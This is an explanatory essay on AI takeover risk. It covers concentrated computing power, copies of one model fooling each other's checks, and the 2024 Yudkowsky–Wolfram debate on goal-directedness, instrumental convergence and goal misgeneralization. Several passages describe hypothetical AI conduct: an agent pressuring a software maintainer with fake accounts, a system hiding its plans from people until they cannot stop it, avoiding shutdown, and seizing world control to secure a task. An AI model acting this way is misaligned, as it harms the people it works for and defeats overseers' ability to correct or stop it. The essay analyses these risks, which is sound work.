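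Computing power is concentrated as well. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. It also notes that many AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, depend almost entirely on these five companies for computing power. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), which counts business relationships between organisations, found that concentration in the supply chain rose between December 2022 and June 2026 even as the number of organisations grew.

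Several companies compete to make the best model, but they rely on the same few suppliers. Those suppliers could help cut off a dangerous AI. But any human or AI that gained control of them could cut off its rivals instead.

Market shares also don't show how different the AIs are. OpenAI ran all of the 10,000 or so agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, so they were hardly independent rivals. Evans and colleagues point out that an agent can now split into copies and give each one a task. In a March talk, *AI With Us, Not Without Us*, Buterin (2026) criticised the vision of enormous, identical data centres that would probably all run the same system.

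Copies of one model are likely to share its flaws, so a trick that fools one may fool them all, including any copy that checks the others. Hendrycks notes that farmers similarly plant different varieties so that one disease can't destroy the whole field. Even separately trained models may have learned the same mistakes from similar data. Before relying on one AI to check another, people would need to test whether the two fail in the same cases.

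## What did Yudkowsky and Wolfram disagree about in 2024?

Wolfram and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether an AI would act against people. Unless one might, people don't need rival AIs to protect them. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk*, a Machine Learning Street Talk podcast released on 11 November 2024, Yudkowsky argued that advanced AI threatens humanity's existence, mainly because it is hard to give an AI the right goals and it may develop others. According to the podcast's summary, Wolfram acknowledged the risks but questioned whether AIs would necessarily develop the goal-directed behaviour that Yudkowsky fears.

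Yudkowsky thinks that if anyone builds superhuman AI with anything like present methods, extinction is the likely result, so he wasn't asking Wolfram to take a small chance seriously. He thinks even the phrase "AI risk" is too mild. MIRI (2025), the research institute where he works, reported his objection that nobody would speak of "asteroid risk" if an asteroid were heading straight for Earth.

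### Is human extinction bad, and by whose standard?

Yudkowsky and Wolfram spent most of the first hour on ethics and consciousness. *Theories With Mentalistic Atoms Are As Validly Called Theories*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes this part from a machine-made transcript. Yudkowsky said that the universe "gets a little darker" every time someone is shot or dies of old age. Wolfram answered, "Viscerally, I agree with you", but said he had a hard time with the claim scientifically. In his view, ethics is about how humans feel, and there is no abstract way to work out what ought to happen. He could imagine people who cared more about the planet than about humans and would be glad if humans were gone.

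The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who relied on someone else's live notes instead of the recording, wrote in *AI #90: The Wall* that Wolfram sounded as if he thought human extinction was good "because what matters is computation". The quoted passages don't support that. Wolfram said he shared the preference for human survival and denied only that science could show the preference to be correct.

Yudkowsky and Wolfram therefore disagreed less than an hour of talk suggests. Galveston didn't have to prove that drowning is objectively bad before it built a seawall. A commenter on the LessWrong post made the same point about AI policy, saying that policymakers can take people's preferences as given and work out what would satisfy them.

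Consciousness matters a little more, because it affects whether a future without biological humans would mean losing everything of value. Wolfram asked whether it would be a good outcome if someone's "thread of consciousness" moved gradually from a failing brain into an AI. Yudkowsky said he didn't believe that only something with the exact design of a human brain can be conscious. So neither man assumed that such a future must be worthless. But Yudkowsky was worried about an AI that kills everyone for its own purposes, which wouldn't carry anyone's thread of consciousness forward.

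### Is "wanting" more than a way of talking?

Wolfram was also reluctant to say that an AI "wants" things. In Mowshowitz's account of the live notes, Wolfram asks whether water wants to fall down. A physicist can describe falling water without mentioning wants, and could in principle describe an AI the same way, as a long series of arithmetic operations. On this view, goals are part of how we describe the machine, and an AI that works in an alien way may have none that we would recognise.

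A year later, in *Future of Science Technology QA November 14 2025 Transcript* (2025), Wolfram suggested that people say the weather has a mind of its own because they can't predict it. Many traditions speak of the spirit of the wind, but hardly anyone would speak of the spirit of a falling ball, since everyone knows where the ball will go.

This is a plausible account of wind spirits, but it leaves out the feature that worries Yudkowsky, which is the ability to find another way to a goal when the first is blocked. The psychologist William James described it in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Iron filings drawn to a magnet will press against a card placed in the way and stay there, whereas Romeo, drawn to Juliet, will climb a wall or find a way round it. Water is like the filings, because it stays behind a dam even when a short climb would let it run down to the sea.

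A goal-directed system, in this sense, reliably brings about a certain kind of outcome by changing its actions when circumstances change. Anyone can test for this by putting different obstacles in the system's way and seeing whether it still reaches the same outcome, without settling whether it has feelings or what it would say about itself. The property comes in degrees. A thermostat can keep a room warm on a cold night but not after its wire is cut, while a cat that wants to get into the kitchen can get around many more obstacles. Testers could do the same with an AI agent. Suppose they ask it to get code into a software project, and the project's maintainer refuses. If the agent reports the refusal and stops, it is behaving like the filings. If it sets up fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, it is behaving like Romeo, who looks for another way to reach the same goal.

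Thinking about the goal is useful even if, as Wolfram can still say, the goal is only a description. He would be right that a lower-level description exists, but one also exists for a burglar, whose neurons follow the laws of physics, and householders still do better to think about what burglars want. One listener's written account of the debate makes a related point about Wolfram's argument that an AI might perceive physics in a way quite alien to us, though it would still appear to us to obey our physics. In that case, people can use their own description to ask whether the AI will kill them, and the AI's view doesn't affect the answer.

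### Why chess is a better comparison than weather

The same distinction underlies Yudkowsky's reply to the coexistence argument. A hurricane's path doesn't depend on where a seawall is low, so a defence that works against one storm will probably work against the next of the same size, and people can improve it a little after each failure. But a capable goal-directed system responds to the defence. If people block one route to its goal, it looks for another, and if it expects them to block its plan, it has a reason to hide the plan until they can't stop it.

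Unpredictability then works against people. In *Belief in Intelligence*, a 2008 blog post, Yudkowsky imagined Garry Kasparov, a former world chess champion, playing a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky isn't good enough at chess to guess either player's next move, but he can still test his belief that Kasparov is better, because it implies that Kasparov will win. In another example from his posts that year, a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict each turn, but he knows they will get there.

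In chess, if the stronger player's Elo rating is D points higher, the weaker player's expected score per game is 1/(1+10^(D/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A strong club player might be rated 2,000 and an elite grandmaster 2,800, so D is 800 and the club player's expected score is 1/(1+10²) = 1/101, or about 0.01. Over a hundred games, the club player can expect roughly one point, which might be one win or two draws. The club player can't always foresee the grandmaster's moves, because anyone who could would play as well as the grandmaster.

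In Wolfram's vocabulary, the result of such a game is a pocket of reducibility, so irreducibility is no objection to Yudkowsky's forecast. We might easily predict that a superhuman AI would defeat us even if we couldn't predict how. Yudkowsky calls this inability to predict how it would win "cognitive uncontainability", and he discussed it and instrumental convergence in an interview with the podcaster Sam Harris that MIRI published.

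Chess is easier to forecast, though, because we know that Kasparov is trying to checkmate his opponent, and we don't know what a future AI will be trying to do. Chess players also start with equal forces, whereas at present people have the advantage of owning the data centres and the power stations. Such an advantage can outweigh skill, since a grandmaster who starts without a queen will usually lose to a strong club player. How long people would keep it depends on how much control they hand over to AIs, and Wolfram expects them to hand over a lot.

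### What an AI would want on the way to something else

Yudkowsky argues that we can predict something about an AI's behaviour without knowing its goal. He relies on instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different goals give an agent the same reasons to gain resources and avoid being stopped. An AI whose goal is to prove theorems can prove more of them with more computers, and more computers would also help an AI whose goal is to make money or fill a warehouse with paper clips. Staying switched on is useful for nearly any goal, so an AI has a reason to avoid being switched off even if it doesn't fear death.

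After the debate, two commenters on LessWrong argued over an AI whose task is to recreate a strawberry cell by cell. One said that this would probably take decades of new technology, so the AI would first need to make sure that no nuclear war wrecked civilisation in the meantime, and taking over the world might be the surest way to do that. The other thought it would be easier to disable the weapons. The first replied that governments would repair them, or build more from stockpiled uranium if the weapons were beyond repair, or mine more uranium if the AI destroyed the stockpiles. To be confident of success, the AI would have to guard every mine and stockpile on Earth or persuade every nuclear power to disarm for good, and an AI that could do either would have something close to the power to rule the world. The danger in this example comes from demanding a high chance of success, over a long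 time, against people who can respond, even though the AI's goal isn't wicked.

Instrumental convergence gives an agent a reason to take power, but other reasons can outweigh it, particularly when the agent is weak or its task is small. An AI that wants to book a flight by six o'clock gains nothing from guarding uranium mines. Even an ambitious agent has to weigh the value of more resources against the effort of getting them and the risk of being caught. Yudkowsky's conclusion depends on an AI with open-ended goals that is strong enough to take what it wants with little effort or risk.

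### Where unintended goals could come from

The two men disagreed less about where strange goals come from. One listener who reviewed the debate on LessWrong was "incredibly frustrated" for the first hour but thought that Wolfram then began to ask the right questions. Wolfram worked through how small accidental quirks in a trained system could produce unwanted behaviour later, and accepted that an AI would probably end up with at least one subgoal that nobody had intended.

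The way networks are trained makes this plausible. A developer scores a network's answers and repeatedly adjusts its millions or billions of numbers to improve the score. This selects for good behaviour on the training cases but doesn't directly control what produces that behaviour. Langosco and colleagues gave an example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained a game-playing agent on levels where a coin always lay at the far right. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end, still avoiding hazards skilfully but pursuing the wrong goal.

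Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, build much of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on this problem. They say that developers grow AIs rather than craft them, a contrast that also comes up in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), an interview with Soares. In one of the book's examples, evolution favoured ancestors who liked sugar because it supplied energy, but their descendants invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and supplies almost none. Someone who knew only what evolution had selected for would have had little chance of foreseeing sucralose.

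Wolfram could accept all of this, since he would expect simple training rules to produce surprises. A listener who knew both men's work well thought they talked past each other here. Wolfram thinks of the odd inner parts of a network as similar to his cellular automata, which behave in complicated ways without pursuing a goal. If he is right, an unintended quirk is an ordinary bug, like the Turing machine that gives 20 when it should give 16. The listener thought Yudkowsky never answered this, partly because Wolfram hadn't put it clearly and partly because they reached it in a rush near the end.

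A reasonable answer is that most quirks probably are ordinary bugs, but developers don't choose networks at random. They train agents to finish long tasks in spite of obstacles, and customers pay for agents that do, so they are selecting for goal-directedness in the sense given above. A quirk in such an agent's arithmetic makes it fail now and then, but a quirk in its goal makes it use all its skill to pursue the wrong thing, as happened with the coin. How often training gives very capable systems the wrong goal is an open question, and the chess and sucralose examples aren't enough to settle it.

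### Would an arbitrary goal be deadly?

According to the LessWrong reviewer, Wolfram compared the range of possible goals to the range of possible mollusc shells. Simple growth rules can produce many different shells, and each ends up with some role in its environment. If goals are like that, an AI with an odd goal that nobody chose would also have some role in the world, and there is no particular reason to expect it to kill anyone.

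The comparison has a biological problem. In the 1960s the palaeontologist David Raup mapped the shapes that a simple model of shell growth allows, and found that real shells leave much of the map empty. Some of the missing shapes may work badly, though others may just never have evolved. The bigger difficulty is that people want to know what happens to the neighbours, and a species can find its place in nature while wiping out others, as the people who settled New Zealand did when they hunted the moa to extinction.

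Showing that a typical AI goal is harmless wouldn't be enough to show that we'd be safe, because a few AIs could still have deadly goals. Suppose that only 1 percent of very capable AIs had a deadly goal, and that people built a hundred of them with independently chosen goals. The chance that at least one had a deadly goal would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. People might still survive in that case, since other AIs might stop the dangerous one.

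Yudkowsky thinks the share of possible AIs that would be deadly is far higher than 1 percent. He and Soares argue that an AI could kill people without hating them, as a side effect of industry on a huge scale, to use the matter and energy they live on, or to stop them from building a rival. Even slight care for people might be enough to prevent this, so the forecast depends on how likely training is to instil it. Today's models learn from human writing and then from human feedback, so their goals are not picked at random. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that decent behaviour in training is weak evidence of what a much more powerful system would choose once it had other options, just as people's taste for sugar looked like a taste for energy until they could make sucralose.

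Near the end, according to listeners, Wolfram told Yudkowsky to make his rough calculations more rigorous, because they didn't share the intuitions the argument relied on. It was a fair request. Yudkowsky has a clear account of why a capable system with an uncaring, open-ended goal would be deadly, but no comparable calculation of how likely training is to produce one, and Wolfram has none showing that it's unlikely.

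### How listeners judged the debate

Plenty of listeners lost patience with Wolfram. Some said he hadn't done the reading and was asking questions that Yudkowsky had answered in his 2008 writing. Under Mowshowitz's post, one commenter who had watched the whole recording defended Wolfram, saying he felt a scientific duty to pick apart even claims he was inclined to accept. Another replied that a scientist preparing for four hours with a specialist should at least skim the specialist's main work. The first commenter answered that many viewers would learn more from watching Wolfram encounter the ideas for the first time than from hearing two experts discuss the finer points.

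*Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk* (2024), a post on the blog New Savanna, was more favorable. It called the conversation long and rambling, but said the two worked hard to understand each other whenever they began to talk past one another, and managed to "find one another" by the fourth hour. Mowshowitz judged from the reports he had read that the conversation was worth having, "but not the conversation most worth having".

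Several people noticed that Wolfram ended up less settled than he began. He reportedly said that he was open to persuasion and couldn't process much of the discussion in real time. One LessWrong commenter took this to mean he would go away and think. The commenter gave a 20 percent chance that within 18 months Wolfram would publicly oppose letting ambitious frontier AI research continue, and a 6 percent chance that he would become more optimistic. When the 18 months ended in May 2026, his talks and essays showed no sign of such opposition, and in June he was still comparatively relaxed.
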